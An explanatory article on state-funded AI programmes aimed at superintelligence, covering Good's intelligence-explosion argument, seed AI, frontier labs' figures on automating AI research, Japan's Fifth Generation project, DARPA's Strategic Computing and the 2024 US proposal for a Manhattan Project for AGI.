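# Government-funded AI projects aimed at superintelligence: national programmes and whose goals they would serve

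## What a government superintelligence programme would be

A government superintelligence programme would be a research project that a state funds and directs, with the declared aim of building an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Governments have funded AI research for decades, and some now include general or superhuman AI in their official plans. A superintelligence programme is much more specific than either, and imprecise terms make it harder to tell whether any government has funded one.

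Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Official documents define it differently, so the definition in each one matters as much as the label. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does the same. People could in principle build a superintelligent system without this process, and a self-improving system could stall well short of human ability, but writers often conflate the two. The American news site Common Dreams, for instance, describes superintelligence as an "advanced, self-improving AI" that far surpasses the best human minds. The US executive branch added to the confusion on 29 September 2026, when it adopted "Super Intelligence"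 as its name for everything the law calls artificial intelligence, whatever the level of capability.

### From Good's argument to seed AI

The idea that self-improvement could lead to superintelligence comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued roughly as follows.

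1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

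The first three steps follow almost directly from the definition. The fourth needs a premise that Good's short statement leaves out, that each round of redesign takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first round takes a year and every later round takes *r* times as long as the one before it. If *r* is below 1, infinitely many rounds fit into 1/(1 − *r*) years, which is two years when *r* is one half. If *r* is exactly 1, a new generation arrives every year and progress is steady. If *r* is above 1, progress slows down. Even when *r* is below 1, an explosion follows only if the gain per round does not dwindle too. Smarter designers lower *r*, while harder remaining problems and waits for experiments and compute (the processing power that AI training uses) raise it. No definition of intelligence determines which of these effects is stronger. Half a century after Good, Yampolskiy (2015),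 in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, was still analysing the limits that computation itself might place on the process.

The fifth step, quoted in an extract on the e-book service Bookmate, makes the machine's value depend on its being obedient enough to tell "us" how to control it. Good did not say who "us" is. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed predictions, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He expected this to require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought.

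The paper has a small connection to the state, well short of a government programme. *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the paper's origins, reproduces a note in which Good traces the text to talks from 1962 and 1963 and thanks a typist at IDA. This is presumably the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone and does not explain how anyone would build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took up that gap in his writings from 2001 onwards. His term "seed AI" means an AI built to start recursive self-improvement by redesigning itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention, begins with perhaps minimal intelligence, and passes human level only after many rounds. Yudkowsky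 argues that people use discoveries to make further discoveries, but their brains have stayed much the same for ten thousand years, whereas a program could change the part of itself that does the thinking.

This lowers the bar for a dangerous or valuable project. On Good's account someone must first build a superhuman machine; on Yudkowsky's, a machine that is mediocre at everything except AI design might be enough. It also puts a great deal of weight on the builders, because whatever goal they put into the seed has to survive every rewrite. (Yudkowsky's own candidate for that goal was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.)

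Seed AI did badly as a forecast. *Boys Who Cried AI* quotes Yudkowsky in 2001 guessing that the final stage would come between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He later shifted his institute from building AGI to warning about it. An old encyclopedia entry, GreaterWrong's *Seed AI*, records no known seed AI and lists three groups then pursuing one, none of them a government body: the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI.

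Present-day systems do not fit the original picture very well. They consist mostly of learned numerical weights, so a model does not become smarter by tidying up its source code. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, can now contribute indirectly by writing training code, running experiments and checking results for the next model. Companies disagree on how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI uses the phrase for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic reserves it for a system that "fully autonomously designs its own successor". Recursive self-improvement has begun under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. A state using OpenAI's definition could announce a "self-improvement" programme that only buys coding assistants for its laboratories.

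### Four questions

Four questions separate a government superintelligence programme from the many projects that resemble one.

1. Does an official document name AGI or superintelligence as the aim?
2. Does it name self-improvement as the means?
3. Does the state pay for the work and direct it?
4. Has anyone built the system?

For the first question, the document has to be a law, a budget, an order, an adopted plan or a contract, and it has to present AGI as something to build. A minister's speech is weaker evidence, and a passage that treats AGI as a risk to guard against is no evidence. For the second, the document must describe AI that improves AI, not just AI that helps with science in general. The third question has two halves because states often fund projects they don't control. Many states fund "sovereign AI", meaning models, chips or data centres that make them less dependent on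 foreign suppliers, but let a company decide what to build. In a government-run project, the state decides what system gets built, who may use it and when it stops. The fourth question requires a working system that does what the first two describe, so a data centre or a prototype of something else doesn't count.

The answers to the four questions have to come from the same programme, as an invented case shows. Suppose the science ministry of a country called Norland adopts a ten-year plan for "AI above human level in every field", and parliament votes four billion dollars for it. The ministry spends the money on a data centre and a Norlandic language model, picks the contractors, and can cancel the work at any annual review. The plan contains nothing about AI systems that do AI research, and after four years the programme has produced a decent chatbot. It passes the first and third questions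 and fails the second and fourth. Now suppose that Norland's defence ministry separately funds a small project on software that designs better versions of itself, for use in drones, with no mention of general intelligence. That project passes the second and third questions and fails the other two. A newspaper could combine the two and report that Norland is building a self-improving superintelligence with public money. It could cite a document for each part of the claim, even though no official has decided to build such a system.

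### Where AI already does AI research

Private companies do most of the work on automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, publish self-reported figures on how far this automation has gone.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, with a target date of March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

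OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agent work had risen to 5.7 days per researcher per day by October, and that staff think the key ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people. OpenAI says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive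 self-improvement.

Anthropic introduced its counterpart, an "R&D Automation Index", on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at this level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

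Both companies used AI systems to grade the tasks. OpenAI's September post describes an "agentic classifier" that judges whether a task succeeded, and leaves out cases where the outcome was uncertain. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains that at Anthropic, Claude agents picked out about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents, looked into how staff had done them, and rated the AI's share of the work. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot rerun either measurement. Researchers also give agents different work as the agents improve, so the March and October percentages may not describe the same kind of task.

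The one substantial outside check comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its findings on 5 November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* report that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora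 sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain.

METR is a strict reviewer. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the research-automation part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence, which relied on a staff survey, did not adequately support the company's conclusion. The November result therefore deserves more weight than the companies' own percentages. It suggests that AI speeds up human researchers a good deal but does not yet replace them.

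Of the four questions, these companies come closest to qualifying on the means, though no system can design its own successor unaided. They don't qualify as state programmes, because investors and customers fund them and executives direct them. A government that wanted such a system would have to take over one of these companies, hire one, or catch up with them.

### What public documents can and cannot show

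Little information is public, even about companies that volunteer figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Public benchmarks measure what a finished model can do, not how much it sped up work on the next one, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges. METR had free access to Anthropic's data, but the company had the right to redact what METR published and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap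 for going faster.

A state has the same two motives and can also make disclosure a crime. Every large military power keeps part of its research budget secret. The United States, for example, publishes the yearly total of its National Intelligence Program but withholds the breakdown by project. Public documents can therefore establish that a programme exists, its stated aim, how much money a legislature voted for it and which office is in charge, but they cannot rule out other programmes. A government can also announce a goal and never fund it, so an announcement does not prove that a programme exists.

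The larger a secret project would have to be, the more a lack of public evidence counts against its existence. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, takes huge data centres, many specialised chips and a good share of the world's few experts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, suppliers know who bought the chips, and colleagues notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. A secret state project built from scratch to rival OpenAI would probably leave traces, so the lack of them is moderately good evidence that no such project exists.

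A smaller project would be easier to hide. If 200 researchers in a classified laboratory each used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does, the agents would cost $120 million over a year of 250 working days. A major power could easily hide that sum in its secret budget. The laboratory would still need compute for its experiments and a strong model to start from, but it could license the model or copy one whose weights are public. The absence of public documents is therefore very weak evidence that no project of this size exists.

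## Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's programmes

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain openly funded the first large state programmes to pursue machine intelligence, paying researchers to build computers that could reason, understand speech or interpret pictures. Japan started first and the other two responded, although the American officials who used Japan's project to justify their own thought Japan was taking the wrong approach.

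### Japan's reasoning computers

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. MITI wanted the fifth to be distinguished by its ability to reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response, describes the goal as machines capable of human intelligence. MITI's technical target, "knowledge information processing", was more modest and roughly meant applied AI working from large stores of facts.

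The ministry had several motives. Japanese firms had long followed American and British computer designs, and MITI wanted to answer the charge that Japan lived off foreign research. Computers of the time also handled written Japanese poorly. In 1982 the ministry and a group of computer companies set up a joint institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to run the project. The project had cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, by the time the follow-up work ended in 1994. That was a modest sum for the industry, given that IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

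ICOT committed to logic programming. A logic program is a list of facts and rules rather than instructions, and running it means finding a proof. Suppose a program contains two facts, that Aiko is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Chie, and one rule, that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When a user asks who Chie's grandparent is, the machine looks for people who satisfy both conditions of the rule, finds Ben and then Aiko, and returns "Aiko" as a by-product of the proof.

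Each such step of reasoning counts as one logical inference. Workstations of the day performed about 100,000 inferences a second. ICOT planned a machine that would perform between 100 million and a billion by having many processors work on different parts of a proof at once. The schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

The institute produced five parallel computers, a programming language called KL1, and software that included a theorem prover, a legal reasoning system and a database manager. It also trained a promising group of young researchers. But there was no market for the machines, for two main reasons.

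One problem was ICOT's programming language. Suppose a program has two rules for getting from Osaka to Sendai, one along the coast and one through the mountains. An ordinary logic-programming system tries the coast and, if it meets a dead end, backs up and tries the mountains. This backtracking is hard to coordinate across many processors, so ICOT's language checked a short entry condition on each rule, committed to one rule that passed, and discarded the rest. If it picked the coast and the coast was blocked, it reported failure even though a good route existed. The machine could therefore miss conclusions that followed from its own facts and rules, which removed much of the reason for using logic.

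The other reason was that ordinary computers improved faster than ICOT expected. Sun workstations and Intel chips, which served a huge general market, were soon faster and cheaper than the specialised machines. A committee that MITI set up credited the project with major contributions, but the ministry was in effect assessing its own work.

MITI's early research themes were inference, large databases, workstations, distributed computing and scientific supercomputers. None of these involved a machine that would design its successor, so the project was not aimed at self-improving AI, even on a generous reading of its claims about intelligence.

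Britain turned down a place in the Japanese project and created the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. It cost about £350 million, of which the government paid roughly £200 million and industry the rest. It supported joint work by companies and universities on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human–computer interfaces. The programme was meant to keep British information technology competitive, not to develop general machine intelligence.

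### The plan for Strategic Computing

The American response was much larger. Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research through its Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping to achieve machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, then withdrew its funding before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's files, but they interviewed many of those involved and found better documents in former employees' garages and attics. Their account is therefore unusually candid for a history of a defence programme.

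The idea came from Robert Kahn, a network engineer who had helped to design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and now ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that three fields were ripe: microelectronics, computers with many processors, and AI. In his view AI had disappointed people mainly because computers were too weak. One estimate of the time put the human brain at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, against about 2 × 10⁷ for a computer of the late 1970s. Kahn's most ambitious hardware target, for signal processing, was 10¹² operations a second by 1990. Taken at face value, these numbers would have left even a fully successful programme a million times short of the brain. (Estimates of the brain's capacity vary enormously, so this shows only how little anyone knew about what "ripe" meant.)

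The programme came closest to the language of superintelligence in the title of Kahn's draft of May 1983, "Strategic Computing and Survivability: A Program to Develop Super Intelligent Computers with Application to Critical Defense Problems". In the text, "super intelligent" meant fast, and able to do some things that people do easily. Kahn warned against imagining "a single box full of microelectronics which fills all needs". He had in mind a family of modules for signal processing, symbolic reasoning, simulation, databases and graphics, which would run the functions of military systems a thousand to ten thousand times faster than existing machines. His speech target was a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

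The final plan, dated October 1983, dropped the phrase from its title and arranged the work as a pyramid. From the bottom up, its layers were:

1. infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a shared service for making chips;
2. microelectronics, including chips made of gallium arsenide, which resist radiation better than silicon;
3. computer architecture, chiefly machines with many processors working in parallel;
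4. AI functions, namely vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists);
5. three military applications.

The overall goal, "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", was at the top. Better chips would make better computers possible, those computers would run better AI, and the AI would go into the applications. The applications would in turn set the requirements for everything below them. For example, the land vehicle needed vision, so it would drive vision research, which would drive the design of computers fast enough to process the images.

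| Application | Service | What DARPA promised in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a pilot in real time with aircraft systems, navigation, tactics and strategy |
| Battle management | Navy | Assess enemy and friendly forces, propose and simulate strikes, write the operations plan and explain it |

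The vehicle's requirements far exceeded what existing systems could do. Expert systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, while the planners thought the vehicle would need 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule applications a second. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when a conventional machine managed 30 to 40 million. The whole computer had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

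The plan did not include a machine that would improve its own design. The closest it came to a feedback loop was MOSIS, the chip-making service in the bottom layer. Researchers sent in a circuit design over the network and received working chips within weeks. They could therefore use existing computers to design new ones, although people still did the design work.

### Japan, the armed services and Congress

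Kahn wanted to fund research and let the uses emerge, and he thought trying to predict them was almost futile. He had taken over DARPA's computing office in 1979 after years of cuts to basic research, and he saw the programme partly as a way to support the university laboratories that depended on DARPA. Robert Cooper, who became director of DARPA in 1981, had to get the money. Cooper came from engineering and the space programme, and he demanded named products, deadlines and milestones. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes Cooper's success in Washington largely to his willingness to say what the technology would be for.

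Fear of Japanese competition made the programme seem urgent. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified a budget of $648 million to $730 million by warning that Japan could take the lead in AI, as it already had in memory chips. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum repeated the warning in a book he wrote with Pamela McCorduck, and then in testimony to Congress. He was not neutral, since Kahn's office had long funded his work. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more.

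Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and judged it to be far behind the United States. Cooper believed that its main concern was machine translation, but he still used the Japanese threat to win support. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with legislators. Congress was genuinely afraid and provided money as a result, but the officials who ran the programme did not share the assessment behind that fear. This is a reason to read official documents about an AI race with caution.

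The armed services influenced the plan in a different way. Cooper expected admirals and generals to ignore chip research but to back a robot scout or a cockpit assistant. The October plan replaced the May draft's underwater vehicle with the land vehicle, which gave each service a project. *Computer technology*, a historical review in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise describes the three systems as "intended to appeal to the military services". A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the applications, but two of its members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped to build the first American air-defence computer network, thought that the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360, complained that the plan favoured "the glamorous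 and speculative" over work that people could do.

Congress approved the programme late in 1983, and President Reagan signed the bill on 8 December. Cooper had put the applications at the top mainly to win support, but by then they had given work on vision, speech and reasoning a military purpose. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group that had grown out of discussions at a Xerox laboratory, objected to this. Its members argued that even theorists of cognition would now be contributing to "killer robots", and asked who would write a robot tank's rules of engagement. They were more comfortable with Kahn's vaguer version. The objection has some force, although the programme would probably have received far less money without the applications.

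### What the applications achieved

Selling the programme affected the engineering of the land vehicle. DARPA had planned for vision research to come first and for the vehicle to use its results, but it started the vehicle first and signed the research contracts late. Carnegie Mellon and Rochester received theirs in January 1985, MIT in August, and three other contractors only in 1986. DARPA also added an extra public demonstration in May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, could not risk experimental parts on that schedule, so it bought most of its components off the shelf.

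The result was an eight-wheeled, eight-ton box with a video camera. Its software looked for the edges of the road in each image, calculated the centre line and steered along it. In the May demonstration, on a fairly straight paved road near Denver, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It travelled 870 metres under visual control and fell back on stored data for the rest. DARPA claimed that the vehicle was a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. In November it passed a harder test, with a sharp curve, a turn at a junction and speeds of up to 10 km/h on the straights. A laser range finder now helped it find the road.

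Roland and Shiman describe the problems that followed. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt on the road confused the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac. One road-following program worked only on flat ground. Its replacement handled hills but failed on curves, and a later version handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. None of this came close to crossing 50 kilometres of open country at 60 km/h. Still, the combination of cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors carried over into later military vehicles and then into driverless cars, so the project probably had the longest influence of the three.

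The other two applications had less visible results. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas built versions of the pilot's associate that ran in flight simulators, but the Air Force never put one into regular service. Battle management got closer to daily use, with Pacific Fleet headquarters adopting an expert system that helped staff reassign ships when one dropped out. The programme also funded DART, a planning tool that helped the military move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had by 1995 saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. If that is even roughly right, DART gave the programme its best return, although it was not one of the three showcase projects.

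Strategic Computing's larger goal of machine intelligence quietly disappeared. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, did not think AI was the next major advance in computing and cut its funding hard. DARPA kept the parallel computers and moved them into a new high-performance computing programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, despite some remarkable technical successes. *ARPA and SCI*, a review essay on their book, explains the failure by arguing that many of the goals were premature and that no amount of coordination would have removed the bottlenecks.

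DARPA's Robert Kahn and Japan's MITI both failed to see how much the personal computer would matter. Companies competing for ordinary buyers later spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars, and their chips overtook the specialised machines that both governments had paid for.

### DARPA and IARPA after 1993

DARPA later returned to research on human-like cognition and also funded systems that keep learning. Its best-known programmes in these areas did not call for a machine that redesigns itself.

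Under its Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme, begun in 2005, DARPA paid teams of researchers to design software that would imitate human cognition, modelled on psychology and the brain. The teams produced designs, but DARPA cancelled the next phase, in which they would have built them. The researchers chose the architecture, and a working version would have had no special ability to improve on it.

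DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, announced in 2017, sounds closer to self-improvement, but its stated aims did not include recursive self-improvement. Most neural networks stop learning once their training ends, and training one on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned about the old one. DARPA wanted systems that would keep learning while in use, apply old skills to new situations and retain what they already knew, within set safety limits. A drone that learns to handle high winds after a few bad flights has become a better flyer, but it has not written a better learning algorithm or designed a second drone that learns faster. The distinction is less clear when a system also adjusts its own rules for learning, as some research systems do.

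The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began work in 2007 as a counterpart to DARPA for the American spy agencies. Its mission statement includes the phrase "overwhelming intelligence advantage", where "intelligence" means what spies collect. Most of its AI work has been practical, such as forecasting political events, searching recorded speech in many languages and monitoring video. The main exception is MICrONS, an ambitious neuroscience project to reverse-engineer a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. The plan was for people to study the tissue and then write better machine-learning algorithms themselves. IARPA publishes most of its research.

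## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body of the US Congress, proposed a national project to build an AI that outdoes people at every mental task, which none of DARPA's programmes had attempted. Congress created the commission in 2000, and it reports each year on how trade with China affects American security. It can recommend laws and spending but cannot enact either. The AGI project came first in its list of more than thirty recommendations.

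### What the Commission asked for

In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commissioners ask Congress to create and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition describes AGI in the ordinary sense, but the second describes superintelligence. Early copies had "usurp" instead of "surpass", so the drafting may have been hasty. The recommendation does not mention AI that improves AI.

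One of the Commission's two specific requests to Congress was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a supplier cannot count on next year's orders. A multiyear contract removes much of that risk for a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

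The other was a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for government orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppose a chip maker has promised its next 100,000 processors to a cloud company, and the Pentagon then places a DX-rated order for 60,000. The chip maker has to fill the Pentagon's order first, so the cloud company gets 40,000 and waits for the rest. The government still pays for the chips. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating does not allow the state to seize private assets. But he thinks it would put the government first in line for new chips, existing data-centre capacity, finished models and electrical transformers, which comes close to command over the whole industry.

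These powers would let the state buy a great deal very quickly, but they don't determine who would run the project. The Commission's project would clearly have been state-funded, but it is unclear whether the government would have run it, because the Commission did not specify whether officials or the contractors would choose the design, who could use the result, or who could stop the work.

### The evidence for a race

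The Commission's supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), assumes that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power. It shows the United States ahead in most of what AI needs. By one estimate it cites, Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world's cloud market, compared with 8% for the three largest Chinese providers, and many Chinese AI companies struggled to get enough computing power.

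China was trying hard to catch up. State-led investment in its chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion. Beijing aimed to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. Huawei claimed that its best AI chip in production reached 80% of the performance of an older Nvidia chip in training language models, although outside analysts thought part of the improvement was only theoretical.

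This is decent evidence of serious competition in AI, but not of a Chinese race to AGI, which the Commission needed to show. According to Ball, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear only in the recommendation, and nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He suspected that some of its writers had added the idea late to test the reaction.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, justified the proposal by telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power", a remark reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. ThePrint reported that he also suggested faster permits for data centres could help, because energy was holding back the training of large models. Helberg's general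 point about technological change doesn't show that a crash programme is the right response. Ball compares AGI to electricity or the computer, which made armies stronger through factories, logistics and communications, and asks how useful a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been.

### What the Commission and Congress did next

The Commission's priorities changed the following year. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists a new federal body for economic statecraft as the top recommendation for 2025. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes a call for a large national effort, this time mainly on quantum technology.

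The USCC working paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but pointed to a different danger. Openly available models need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can deploy them widely, collect industrial data and improve their products even without the best chips. If that is right, China could gain a lasting advantage without winning a race to AGI, and an American crash programme would not prevent it.

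USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission made 30 recommendations, centred on AI, chips and data security. Two years after the call for a race, it still found the United States significantly ahead of China in computing power, the resource that a Manhattan Project for AGI would need most. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) attributes this lead mainly to export restrictions.

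Congress has not created the project, but it has told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

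By late 2026, opinion in Congress had moved further from the Commission's proposal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for tighter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill and new Democratic majorities eager to investigate AI companies. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with some bipartisan support.

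### How large a project could be

The Commission gave no budget. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to work one out by asking what the United States could build if it spent as large a share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. By their estimate, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and NASA cost 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion. They assume that money and political support are available and that the government pools the private sector's chips. They do not predict or recommend such a project.

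Their first estimate starts from the Apollo figure and multiplies out.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80% of it, or about $195 billion a year.
2. In the first year a dollar buys chips capable of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Each later year it buys 1.3 times as much as the year before, so three years of purchases equal 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, times the first year's. The total is about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
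3. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations at full speed.
4. In practice the chips do only 40% of the arithmetic that they could, but using less precise numbers doubles their speed. The combined factor is 0.8, and the result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho value the AI chips already in the United States at about $99 billion and project that American buyers will add about $230 billion worth a year. Together these would equal about 27 million H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2023. Running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by their figures, or closer to 2 × 10²⁹ under the first estimate's efficiency assumptions. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest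 model known in mid-2025.

They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Power stations above three gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use its priority powers to direct that equipment to the project. The government could also expand a site under construction and draw on nearby plants. They calculate that expanding the planned data centre at Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of the state's generating capacity.

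The power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 27 million H100s with cooling would need about 38 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, but that alone does not bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts. Berg and Ho appear to have also assumed that a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic draws 40% of its peak power. Chips use a good deal of power while they wait for data, and without that assumption the estimate would be about 18 gigawatts. Finding 18 gigawatts in one place by 2027 would be far harder, although a project that split the work among several sites would need less at each.

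Time would also limit a national project. Developers work up to a large training run through smaller experiments, each of which has to finish before they can design the next. A government can buy more chips but cannot shorten this sequence much. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might create the political will for a national project but also cut off its supply of chips.

### What companies already spend

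Private spending has since passed these sums, which looked enormous in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. That is about three times the annual Apollo figure, six times the annual Manhattan figure, and roughly equal to the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's whole three-year programme would cost.

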